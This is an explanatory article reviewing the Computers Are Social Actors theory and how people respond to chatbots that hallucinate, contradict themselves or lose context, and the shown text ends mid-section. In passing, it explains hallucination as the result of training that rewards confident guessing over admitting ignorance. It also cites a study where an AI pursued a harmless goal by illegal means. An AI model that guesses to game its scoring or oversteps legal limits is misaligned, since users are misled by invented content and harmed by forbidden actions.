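# Can the "Computers Are Social Actors" theory explain how people react when AI is inconsistent, makes things up or loses context?

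## What does the theory say, and which AI failures are in question?

"Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA) is a communication research theory about how people behave towards machines. Its central claim is that people unthinkingly apply the rules of human interaction to a computer whenever it gives off enough of the signals they normally get from one another. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University developed it in the 1990s, mostly from laboratory experiments with desktop computers. Researchers have since extended it to voice assistants, robots and chatbots. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and they go wrong in ways those desktop computers didn't. They produce invented facts, contradict their own earlier answers and lose track of what the user said ten minutes ago.

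### The media equation

CASA is the part of a broader claim that deals with computers. In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass argued that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. The title refers to their equation of media with real life. They drew on thirty-five studies, some about politeness towards computers and others about things like objects flying at the viewer on a screen.

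Reeves and Nass meant the claim to apply to everyone, including programmers, during calm, ordinary use, and not just to small children confused by television or people pleading with a frozen laptop. They did allow that people can reason their way out of the response and treat a screen as a screen. But they wrote that this takes effort, and that people tend not to manage it when they're tired or distracted.

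Reeves and Nass attributed this reaction to "old brains". For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, they argued, anything that behaved socially was a person, so a brain that responded to the signs of a person without checking would hardly ever have been wrong. Computers arrived far too recently for evolution to have added the check, so people still react socially first and realise only afterwards, if at all, that they are dealing with a machine. Reeves and Nass retell a story about a congressional hearing on television violence, where the entertainer Shari Lewis gave some testimony through her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with the puppet, and it took people a moment to laugh.

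This evolutionary explanation is plausible but largely untested. The experiments measured what people did in front of computers, and a habit learned in childhood would have produced the same results as an inherited reflex. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, leave both origins open. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains that if the response evolved, thirty years of living with computers should not change it, because brains don't change that fast. A learned habit, however, could fade with time.

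### Cross out "person", write "computer"

Reeves and Nass described their method as very simple. A researcher starts with a social science finding about how people treat each other, such as that people like those who flatter them, and replaces one of the people with a computer. This gives the prediction that people will like a computer that flatters them. The researcher then repeats the original experiment with the same substitution, for example using a computer tutor instead of a human one. If the results match the human ones, people are applying the social rule to the computer too. In the best-known case, people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating.

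The experimenters looked for a difference in behaviour between two groups who had done nearly identical things. One advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on asking people whether they treat computers socially, which they would deny, as the theory requires.

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether people would behave like teammates with a computer as readily as they do with strangers. The 56 undergraduates in the study, all used to computers, did a standard exercise called the Desert Survival Problem. They ranked twelve items, such as a flashlight and a pistol, by how much each would help someone stranded in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer about every item and made a final ranking.

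The experimenters told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and told the rest that they were individuals working with a green computer. Separately, they told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the other half that only their own work counted. The computer's side of the exchange was the same for everybody. It used a formula to disagree with every student to the same degree, for example by ranking fifth whatever item the student ranked second.

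Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought the computer more similar to themselves, rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings further towards the computer's. The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, was 12.46 for the feeling of being a team and 10.80 for the shift in rankings, where chance alone would give a value near 1. The blue-team label had no measurable effect, with an F below 1 on every measure. Nass and colleagues suggested that a label may only work when it leads people to feel that they depend on one another. However, in VentureBeat's *New book says we relate to our computers like humans*, an interview about his later book, Nass described an experiment in which tying a coloured cloth around a computer was enough for people to rate the machines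 on their side as better and more helpful.

The desert study had no group of students with a human partner. When Nass and colleagues wrote that teaming up with a computer has the same effects as teaming up with a person, they were comparing their results with published research on human groups. That comparison supports the claim that the effects follow the same pattern, but not that they are equally strong. People who say that we treat computers "just like" humans often confuse the two claims.

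In a second example, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people work with talking computers whose only hint of gender was the voice. They tested for three gender stereotypes and found all three. People rated a computer with a female voice as the better teacher on love and relationships and one with a male voice as the better teacher on computers, and they found praise more convincing when it came in a male voice. Nobody had misled them about where the voices came from, and they agreed afterwards that stereotyping a computer by gender would be ludicrous. The voices were recordings of human speakers, but a later experiment used unmistakably synthetic speech, with one voice pitched high and one low, and people still took the "male" machine's advice more often. This suggests that participants in the first study weren't simply reacting to the human on the recording.

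### A reaction without a belief

Nass and his colleagues spent years rejecting "anthropomorphism" as the name for this response. For them, the word involved a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", a definition Lombard and Xu quote from Nass and Youngme Moon. A mindless response needs no such belief. Something in the situation triggers a script, a remembered pattern of how such encounters go, and the person follows it without asking whether it suits a machine. Nass and Moon reviewed the whole programme in 2000 and concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results.

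The teammate paper draws the contrast most concretely. Only some people yell at their cars, and they do it knowingly and for a few seconds. The social responses in the desert experiment lasted the whole session, about fifty minutes. The students were unaware of them, and the experimenters had predicted them from theory. Reeves and Nass thought that true anthropomorphism was rare. They picked experienced computer users for the politeness work because they expected such people to be the last to believe a computer has feelings.

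Outside this school, "anthropomorphism" usually means any attribution of human traits or mental states to something non-human, whether or not the person would stand by it on reflection. This difference in meaning has caused much confusion in the later literature. Still, the narrow distinction has lasted. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (November 2026), a paper on simulated conversations between users and assistants, draws the line where Nass and Moon did.

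The argument is slightly suspect, though, because the evidence for mindlessness is largely that people behaved socially and then denied it, and they may have denied it out of embarrassment. Lombard and Xu cite work in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they noticed something odd at the time. Nass and Moon conceded a bigger gap, writing that CASA "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". This gap matters in practice for chatbots, because a user who types "you lied to me" may believe the machine meant to deceive them or may be following the social script for catching someone in a lie, and the words are the same either way.

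### Two conditions

CASA doesn't cover every machine. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, pull two conditions out of the early papers.

First, the machine has to present enough social cues for people to classify it, without deliberating, as something that deserves a social response. Lombard and Xu list the cues that Nass had in mind: language, voice, a face, shows of emotion, interactivity, apparent attention to the user, and the filling of a social role such as teacher. Nass also counted autonomy and unpredictability as a likely trigger, which is a problem for the view that the theory requires a steady machine. Nobody has said how many cues are enough. Gambino and colleagues are confident that gluing googly eyes to a stapler is not enough, but they doubt that a universal threshold exists, since a baby may see two dots and a line as a face when an adult does not.

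Second, people must take the machine as the source of the message rather than a channel for someone else's. People aren't polite to a telephone, for example, even though it carries language and voice. A rival explanation is that computer users are really responding to the programmer. Reeves and Nass asked participants in their politeness experiments about this, and none reported having thought of the programmer. Those who had used two computers also assumed that the same programmer was responsible for both, yet they treated the two machines differently. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran a sharper test. They gave everyone an identical interaction, but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, the instruction should make no difference.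 The results supported the view that people treat the computer itself as the source.

A chatbot seems to pass both tests easily. It produces fluent language, responds to what the user typed, and often fills a role that used to belong to a tutor or an assistant. There is also no obvious human behind any given sentence, because no programmer wrote it.

### Three ways a chatbot goes wrong

**Hallucination** is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. For example, someone writing about the history of a local bridge asks a chatbot for sources, and it gives a believable author, journal and page range for an article that does not exist.

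Part of the cause is what the model learns from its training text. Millions of references share the same shape, so it learns thoroughly what a reference looks like, but it learns little or nothing of the literature on this particular bridge. The rest is incentives. Suppose that developers score a model on test questions, with one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however poor the odds, and training towards a higher score trains the model to guess confidently. If developers instead take away *c* points for each wrong answer, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model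 should answer only when it's more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of three, only when it's more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

**Inconsistency** means that an AI's answers, manner or ability vary or conflict when the user expects them to stay the same. For example, a woman asks whether she can take two common medicines together and reads that it's fine. When she asks again the next day in the same words, she reads that she should avoid it.

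Much of the inconsistency comes from chance. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a 70 per cent chance of opening the reply and "no" 30 per cent, two people who ask the same question will get opposite openings 42 per cent of the time. The model builds the rest of the reply on that opening, so a "no" is followed by a fluent paragraph of reasons for no. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which at low values makes the most likely token almost certain to be chosen. This only partly solves the problem, because a small change in the wording of the question shifts the probabilities themselves.

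A chatbot's manner can also change, often because of a new version of the model. A user who has had months of warm, rambling conversation may open the app one morning and find the replies brisk. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, include these unannounced updates among the forces that reshape a person's relationship with a chatbot without the person learning that a company made a decision. They also cite reports of people grieving when a companion chatbot changes or disappears. Although the update is maintenance to the company, the user finds the same name and the same app behaving differently, so the change is as much a form of inconsistency as a flat contradiction is.

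**Context loss** is an AI's failure to use something said or agreed earlier, in the same conversation or a previous one. For example, a man planning a dinner tells a chatbot that one guest can't eat nuts, and forty messages later it suggests a dessert with an almond base.

A language model can lose context because it keeps nothing between one reply and the next. Each time, the software sends it the conversation so far, and the model works from that text. Only a limited amount of text fits in the model's context window, so when a conversation outgrows it, the software has to cut or summarise the older parts. The mention of nuts may be lost at that point. It may also still be in the window but have too little influence on the reply, which is a separate fault with the same result for the guest. Nothing carries over between conversations unless the product saves it and puts it back.

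No single rate of these failures would be very informative, because the same system can look excellent or alarming depending on what is counted. If a model gets 99 of every 100 factual statements right and its errors fall independently, about 26 per cent of answers containing thirty such statements will include at least one falsehood. The rate also depends on the task. A chatbot that can look things up has less need to guess than one relying on its training alone, and questions about an obscure bridge are harder than questions about the Eiffel Tower. Better models can make these failures rarer, but can't rule them out as long as the software draws words at random and its context window is limited.

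These failures may matter just as much to the user when they are rare. People who expect errors check for them, but an error from a chatbot that has been right for three months is a surprise. Fabes and colleagues include breaches and surprises among the critical incidents that can change how a person deals with a chatbot from then on.

Longer context windows let chatbots take in much more text before any drops out, so a single sitting seldom reaches the limit. Stored memory has made a bigger difference. Fabes and colleagues emphasize "stateful" chatbots, which carry information from one conversation to the next. They argue that the user at interaction 500 faces a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, and one that the user has partly shaped. Stored memory fixes some context loss but also creates new problems. A saved note may be wrong or out of date, and a chatbot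 that brought up the user's nut allergy last week has given the user good reason to expect it to do so again this week. Forgetting therefore looks more like carelessness in a chatbot that usually remembers than in one that has no memory.

### Machines that never varied

The computers in the original CASA experiments did none of this. According to Heyselaar, every participant in the politeness experiment got the same twenty facts in the same order, took the same test, and was told they had answered the same eight of twelve questions correctly. Participants believed the computer was choosing facts to suit them from a stock of a thousand. The computer in the desert experiment followed a formula. Gambino and colleagues describe the typical machine of the period as a desktop computer that gave preprogrammed responses.

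Nass saw the computer's consistency as its great attraction. Psychologists who study flattery, for example, need an assistant to do the flattering, and a human assistant never does it quite the same way twice. A computer does, and Nass told VentureBeat that this made it the perfect confederate. Because everything else stayed the same, any difference between two groups had to come from the one thing the experimenters had changed. This was good experimental practice, but it also meant that nobody found out how people react when the computer itself is inconsistent.

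The machines were also truthful, or at least people thought so. Reeves and Nass reviewed the philosopher H. Paul Grice's rules of good conversation and singled out the first, that speakers should say what is true, as the one rule computers follow pretty well. Computers might be tactless, they wrote, but "at least they tell the truth". That was a fair remark in 1996 about a machine that displayed whatever a programmer had typed into it.

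Fabes and colleagues treat this history as a limit on the theory, because the founding experiments mostly involved single sessions with fixed-rule computers, and a chatbot that adapts to its user over months is a different kind of thing. They may be right, but neither of CASA's two conditions mentions consistency or truth. A chatbot that invents a journal article still writes well and is still the evident source of what it writes, so on paper the theory applies to it as well as to a desktop computer. However, a theory can depend on something its experiments never varied, and no one would notice until that thing began to vary. It is therefore an open question whether CASA carries over to a machine that may give a different answer tomorrow.

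## Do people still respond socially to computers?

CASA can only explain how people react to a failing chatbot if people still respond socially to machines that work properly. Much of the evidence for these social responses is thirty years old, and the best-known result, on politeness, failed to replicate in 2022.

### The politeness experiment

Students usually speak more kindly about a lesson when the teacher asks how it went than when someone else does. In 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber tested whether people show computers the same courtesy.

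According to Heyselaar, who later repeated the experiment, it began with a tutoring session in which the computer displayed facts about American culture, for example that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, students marked how much they already knew about it. They then took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions and wrongly believed that each question had a correct answer.

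Next, the computer scored the test one question at a time. It told the student whether each answer was right, then displayed praise for its own teaching, along the lines of "this computer performed extremely well". The praise made it clear what a polite reply would be. Finally, the student rated the tutoring and the scoring from 1 to 9 on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair". Ten students gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten with pencil and paper.

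The experimenters took out almost everything that might make the computer seem like a person. It had no face or voice, and its on-screen text used "this computer" rather than "I" and never mentioned feelings.

Students who answered on the computer they were rating gave it an average of 5.6, and those who answered on the other computer gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less from person to person. The experimenters had predicted this too, because they expected tactful answers to be more alike than honest ones.

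The averages differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. A study this small can suggest that an effect exists, but it's a poor guide to the effect's size. With ten people in each group, a difference has to exceed roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were modest, only a sample that happened to exaggerate it would have given a positive result.

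### The same experiment in 2022

Heyselaar followed the original scripts and materials but left out the pencil-and-paper group. She recruited 132 participants, mostly young women, through Radboud University in the Netherlands. After a computer had taught them, 74 people rated it on that same computer and 58 rated it on the one next door. Both groups gave it an average of 5.7. The difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), was −0.03. The spread of the answers was also nearly the same.

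With this many people, the margin of error on *d* is about a third of a standard deviation either way, so the replication rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the original but could easily have missed a small one. Reliably detecting a *d* of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group.

Heyselaar gives several reasons for caution. She couldn't get the original model of computer, and politeness is only one of the social rules that Nass and his colleagues tested. Her most interesting doubt is that participants, now used to devices that share data through the cloud, may have assumed that the first computer could access what they typed into the second, and so been polite on both.

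The averages fit this idea slightly better than they fit the idea that politeness has disappeared. If people had become honest, we might expect both groups to give scores near the 4.5 that the original students gave on the other computer. Instead, both gave scores near the polite one. This is weak evidence, though, because Stanford students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 may use a nine-point scale differently, and Heyselaar did not measure what her participants assumed about the network.

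The same doubt would complicate a politeness test on chatbots. Someone who opens the same chatbot on a phone and then on a laptop may well think of it as one chatbot, and would then have no "other computer" to be honest with.

FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists another failure besides Heyselaar's in its public record of replications. In a 2020 experiment, Leichtmann and Nitsch looked for the politeness effect with robots and didn't find it. The experiment appears in FORRT's entry *Are People Polite to Computers?*, which covers the fuller 1999 report of the politeness work.

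### Did the novelty wear off?

Heyselaar's explanation is that CASA applies only to new technology. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was a novelty. People tend to rate new technology generously at first, but less so over time. She cites robot tutors that initially taught children better than traditional methods but lost the advantage after three weeks. In another study, people chatted with a bot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and their ratings of its intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. If she is right, people could stop treating today's chatbots socially within a generation.

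Heyselaar's experiment can't establish this, because it used one familiar kind of machine and didn't vary its novelty. Her main support is a pattern in earlier studies, which found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. It's hard to see why a chatbot would have been less novel in 2003 than a navigation system was two years later, or why robots would have become familiar by 2021. She also counts a 2018 experiment on politeness to smartphones among the studies that found social responses, though few devices were more familiar by then.

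The Mitsuku ratings are ambiguous too. People also lose interest in a dull acquaintance, without ceasing to treat the acquaintance as a person.

Two more mundane explanations fit the failed replication at least as well. The original study may have overestimated the effect. Alternatively, people who are used to machines that speak, have names and say "I" may no longer get enough social cues from a machine that does not, perhaps because they have learned separate habits for dealing with computers. Neither explanation implies that people will stop responding socially to chatbots, which give far more cues than the 1994 tutor did.

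### Machines compared with people

The politeness experiment compared two computers. Other studies compare a computer with a person to test whether people respond to both equally strongly. In an early example, *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used structured text conversations and found that people behaved differently with computers than with people.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, participants dealt with, or imagined dealing with, a machine or a human whose performance was the same. The table gives some of the differences in their responses as Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative number means a weaker response to the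 machine.

| Response to the partner | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
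| Sense of a real social partner | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust in behaviour, such as reliance | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Aligning with the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

People don't treat machines exactly as they treat humans. They share less money with a machine than with a person, feel less guilty towards it, and consider it less competent even though it performed equally well.

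Differences in alignment, reliance and stated trust were all near zero. For alignment, which includes taking advice and matching a partner's behavior, the data were about nineteen times more likely if there is no difference than if there is one. For reliance, they were about thirteen times more likely. The evidence on stated trust is weaker, so a modest difference is still possible.

Equal reliance may have little to do with social behaviour, so it is limited evidence for CASA. If a machine performs as well as a person, someone who regards it purely as a tool, like a calculator, has just as much reason to rely on it. Disclosing personal information is better evidence because people have less practical reason to confide in a tool, but only nine studies measured it.

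The negative results don't show that the social response is missing. Zhou and colleagues mention experiments with Cyberball, an on-screen game in which players throw a ball to one another and can leave someone out. Participants made up for the exclusion when the excluded player was a machine, but less than they did for a human, as one would expect if people apply a weaker form of the social rule to machines.

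The results behind these averages also vary a lot, and some of the variation matters for chatbots. The gap in perceived agency was −1.25 in face-to-face encounters, which in practice means robots, but −0.37 through a computer, with an interval that just includes zero. The gap in liking almost vanished when the machine and the human looked the same, as they do in a text window. People held machines much less responsible when they imagined the encounter (−0.63), but the gap was only −0.19 in live laboratory studies, of which there were just three. People may therefore respond to a text chatbot more as they would to a human than the table suggests.

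However, none of the generative AI studies that Zhou and colleagues found met their criteria, so the table covers older machines, many of them rule-based or secretly operated by a human. Most of the studies also involved only one encounter.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible view in a meta-analysis of how customers respond to automated and human staff. They describe automated agents as hybrids that feel both humanlike and machinelike to customers.

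*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in two randomised trials. The 492 participants went through a text version of the "Fast Friends Procedure", a method for making strangers feel close quickly. They read replies that the researchers had collected beforehand from human partners or from the model. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the model created more closeness than the humans did, but only when it was labelled as human.

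This is a problem for the strongest version of CASA, because a label should make little difference if people respond automatically to cues in the text. Reeves and Nass thought that overriding a social response took effort, but here a label was enough to remove the model's advantage over humans. Losing that advantage doesn't mean the model got no social response, though.

### Chatbots with and without human touches

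Researchers can also compare two versions of a chatbot, one with more human-like cues than the other, instead of comparing a chatbot with a person. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of such comparisons for text-based agents. It bears directly on CASA's claim that cues trigger social responses. It doesn't show how responses to a chatbot compare with responses to a person, because an added cue may raise the response a great deal and still leave it well below the response to a person.

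*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeats one such experiment, which Liebrecht and Van der Weegen published in 2019. The original tested whether a brand's chatbot does better when it writes in a "conversational human voice", a personal, informal style. In the repeat, the style still increased people's sense of social presence, which in turn increased their liking for the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

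Heyselaar's novelty explanation predicts smaller effects. We would also expect them if people now take fluent, friendly writing for granted, so that a bit more of it adds less. Replications also often find smaller effects than the original studies, whatever the subject.

For *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots different personalities in three experiments with 395 people. Two of the experiments used live language models. Aggressive humour lowered people's satisfaction and sense of social presence, while friendly humour tended to raise them. People evidently care about a chatbot's manner as well as its answers. But participants in the third experiment seem to have perceived a personality that wasn't human. When they rated a chatbot on a standard human personality questionnaire, their answers didn't group into the five traits that psychologists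 find in people.

Dregger and colleagues also write that CASA's core assumption "remains valid", citing a 2026 paper by Xue and colleagues on AI fitness coaches in the home, such as those in exercise mirrors. According to *CASA in Action*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, Xue and colleagues used text mining and a survey to link features of the coach, such as a human-like voice or a points system, to users' trust, and trust to how actively people exercised with it.

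The study only weakly supports the core assumption. It starts from CASA and examines which features build trust. People may trust a fitness coach because they respond to it socially or because its exercise plans work, and a survey of their trust can't easily separate the two. Exercise mirrors are also fairly new, so the study can't test Heyselaar's objection that social responses fade with familiarity.

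### Politeness in everyday use

People seem to be less polite to an AI than to one another. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues, who found that people became less polite as a conversation went on, and did so faster with an AI than with another person. It also cites Lumer and Buschmeier, who found that people softened what they said for human partners and were more direct with an AI.

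These findings may be weaker evidence against CASA than they seem, because the 1994 experiment tested a different kind of politeness. The question was whether people soften a judgement when the computer asks for one, and someone who never types "please" might still do that.

Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT with 10,784 conversations between people, and measured how closely each reply matched the previous message in features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. Hedging and softening were associated with closer matching between humans, but with weaker matching when ChatGPT did it. Giving the other party room to shape the exchange was associated with closer matching in both cases.

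So one social cue worked in the same direction for the chatbot as for a person, and another worked in the opposite direction. This is hard to explain if people simply apply human rules to machines. But the two sets of conversations were quite different. The humans were peers chatting about set topics, while many ChatGPT users wanted something done, and a hedge may annoy someone who is waiting for an answer. Mitiaeva and Xiao checked that changes of topic and message length didn't explain the result, but they couldn't give both groups the same purpose.

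### Which responses hold up

The strongest evidence that people respond socially to current chatbots concerns the chatbot's manner. A more personal style makes a chatbot feel more like a social partner, and hostile humour puts people off. Good evidence also shows that people can feel close to a language model through text alone, though less so when they know it is a machine. People probably rely on a chatbot about as much as on an equally capable person, but this evidence comes from older machines, and the reliance may reflect good sense more than social habit. The theory became famous for the finding that people are polite to a computer when it asks them to evaluate it, but this response now has the least support.

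None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot fails. The 1994 tutor and its 2022 copy worked as intended. Zhou and colleagues required the machine and the human to perform equally well, which removed any difference in reliability. In the closeness trials, the researchers prepared the replies before the conversation began, so the model could not lose track of it. The nearest thing to evidence about failure comes from everyday use. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. They found some friction in 49.7 per cent, arising from users as well as from the model. But they had no matching conversations with human helpers, so we can't tell from their figures whether people treat a chatbot's mistake as they would treat a person's.

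## What does the theory predict when a machine errs or contradicts itself?

The best-known CASA experiments used machines that worked as intended, but the researchers who developed the theory also studied failure and inconsistency. Reeves and Nass wrote that people like predictable surroundings, so the more closely a technology follows social rules, the more people should enjoy using it. By the same reasoning, a machine that breaks those rules should put people off, as an unreliable person would. In *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents*, Clay, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) apply this reasoning to chatbots. They expect a chatbot that ignores social conventions to provoke the same negative reactions as a person who ignores them, including discomfort and distrust.

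This is too general to predict how people will react when an AI invents a source or loses track of a user's allergy. To predict that, we need specific rules about how people treat one another and some evidence that they apply those rules to machines.

### Who gets the blame

People tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on something else, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. When two people work together, each can easily blame the other, although people are usually less willing to blame a partner they feel close to.

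Youngme Moon and Nass tested this rule on computers in *Are computers scapegoats?* (1998), using similarity in place of closeness. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) had already shown, in an experiment with 48 participants, that a few simple cues can give a computer a dominant or submissive personality, and that people respond to it as they would to a person with a similar personality. In the 1998 study, people worked with a computer whose personality either matched their own or didn't, on a task that turned out well or badly. People with a matching computer were more willing to credit it for a success and less willing to blame it for a failure.

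The effect of similarity is better evidence for CASA than the blame itself, because people often blame tools without treating them as teammates, as when a golfer curses a putter. People don't excuse ordinary tools for having a personality like their own, so if they excuse a computer for that reason, they are probably following a rule they learned with other people.

Other tests of the self-serving bias have given mixed results. In *Equipment malfunctions and attribution of causality*, 71 per cent of respondents blamed themselves for the malfunction and only 24 per cent blamed the machine, nearly the reverse of what the bias predicts. A supporter of CASA could reply that ordinary equipment gives too few social cues for the theory to apply. That reply is weaker for *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), an experiment with 202 users of Microsoft Office, whose "interface agents" included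 cartoon helpers such as the paperclip Clippy. Participants did not always take credit for success and blame the agent for failure, but they did blame an agent more for a failure when it had more autonomy.

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students to find three hidden treasures with the help of a phone app, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. They then told each student that he or she had come either first or 68th out of 74 players, regardless of the real result. The students who "lost" did not differ significantly from the "winners" in how responsible they held the app or themselves, though the difference for themselves came close to significance (*p* = 0.06).

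With so few people, the study could have missed anything but a large effect. It also measured blame poorly, by asking students whether the app had "deliberately acted in the given way". Someone could think that the app's bad directions made them lose without thinking that it gave them deliberately. The less sociable students felt less in control after losing than after winning, as the bias predicts, but they also tended to see less intention in the app. They seem to have denied responsibility for the failure without blaming the app for it.

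In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) drew on CASA to compare how much people blame AI and human drivers for car accidents. They also varied the driver's gender and whether the victim survived. According to Jia and colleagues, people blamed the AI driver more, partly because they saw it as unlike a human driver. This fits Moon and Nass's finding that people blame a machine less when it resembles them. But the study doesn't test the self-serving bias, because participants were judging someone else's accident rather than a failure of their own. The result also differs from Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which people on average held machines less responsible than humans.

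How much people blame a machine may depend on how much it seems to do by itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI more than the person using it when the person set a harmless goal and the AI used illegal means to reach it. But Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) note in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people hold an AI responsible even when it only advises a human, as chatbots usually do.

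In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass also describes how he redesigned the unpopular Clippy to recover from its failures by finding a common scapegoat, a tactic unpopular people use to make friends. Whenever a user marked Clippy's help as useless, the new version displayed an angry message about Microsoft's help system, opened an e-mail of complaint to the company and urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed it to twenty-five people, and all of them loved it. He doesn't mention a comparison group, and the participants may simply have enjoyed the joke. Still, the new Clippy's help was no better than before, so how a machine behaves after an error may affect people's reactions as much as the error does.

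### Machines whose parts don't match

The work on inconsistency also began with findings about people, which Gong and Nass (2007) review in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*. In one study, students liked an imaginary person less when that person's traits clashed. In another, people rated someone as less stable and less sincere when that person's words were friendly but their manner was hostile, or the reverse. Psychologists have also found that a mismatch between what people say and how they look while saying it is a major sign of deception.

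Katherine Isbister and Nass tested this with a stick figure in 2000. They made its posture and its language each either extroverted or introverted, so that the two matched for some participants and clashed for others. People found the figure less persuasive and judged it more harshly when its posture and language clashed. The following year, Nass and Kwan Min Lee ran a similar experiment with a synthetic voice. They varied how the voice sounded, including its loudness and speed, separately from the personality of the words it spoke. People trusted the voice more when its sound matched its words.

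Gong and Nass then tested a more basic mismatch, between human and artificial. They filmed and recorded a drama student for the human face and voice. The artificial face was a computer animation called Baldi, and the artificial voice came from a speech synthesiser. To pair the human face with the synthetic voice, the actor learned to move his lips in time with the synthesiser. Eighty undergraduates each heard the same nine intimate questions from one of the four possible pairings of face and voice, such as what they felt most guilty about having done, and typed their answers.

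| Face and voice | Words per answer | Trust (1 to 7) | Seconds to answer each item about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both human | 17.7 | 4.96 | 4.2 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 11.2 | 4.35 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic face, human voice | 9.0 | 4.30 | 5.1 |
| Both synthetic | 11.3 | 4.96 | 4.2 |

These averages combine equal numbers of men and women. The trust ratings support the consistency rule most clearly. People trusted the fully synthetic agent as much as the fully human one, and trusted both mismatched agents less. They also took longer to judge the mismatched agents. The word counts support the rule less convincingly. Students wrote much more for the fully human agent than for any other, but they wrote no more for the fully synthetic agent than for the human face with a synthetic voice. They wrote only about two more words per answer when the synthetic face had a matching voice, and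 with twenty people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Women also found the mismatched agents stranger and more unpleasant, but men did not. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 80 other students listened to the agents read book reviews. But for anything that depended on understanding, a clear voice mattered more in that experiment than a consistent agent. People preferred reviews in the human voice whichever face went with it. This suggests that people will put up with some inconsistency in a machine, such as a chatbot, if the alternative is less useful to them.

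Everyone in the first experiment could tell which faces and voices were synthetic, so, as in the earlier CASA work, people reacted to social cues without any false belief about the machine. But Gong and Nass concluded that people put artificial faces and voices in a different category from human ones. This counts against the strongest version of CASA, in which people treat anything humanlike as human. If they did, a synthetic voice would not clash with a human face.

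### Conflicting cues and changing conduct

In all four of these experiments, people received the conflicting cues at the same moment, and each mismatched agent stayed mismatched in the same way throughout. When a chatbot contradicts itself, the conflict is between answers given at different times, and each answer can be coherent on its own. When the woman in the earlier example asks about her two medicines on Monday, the wording and tone of the reply suit its message that the combination is fine. Tuesday's warning is equally coherent. She notices the contradiction only if she asks on both days and remembers Monday's answer.

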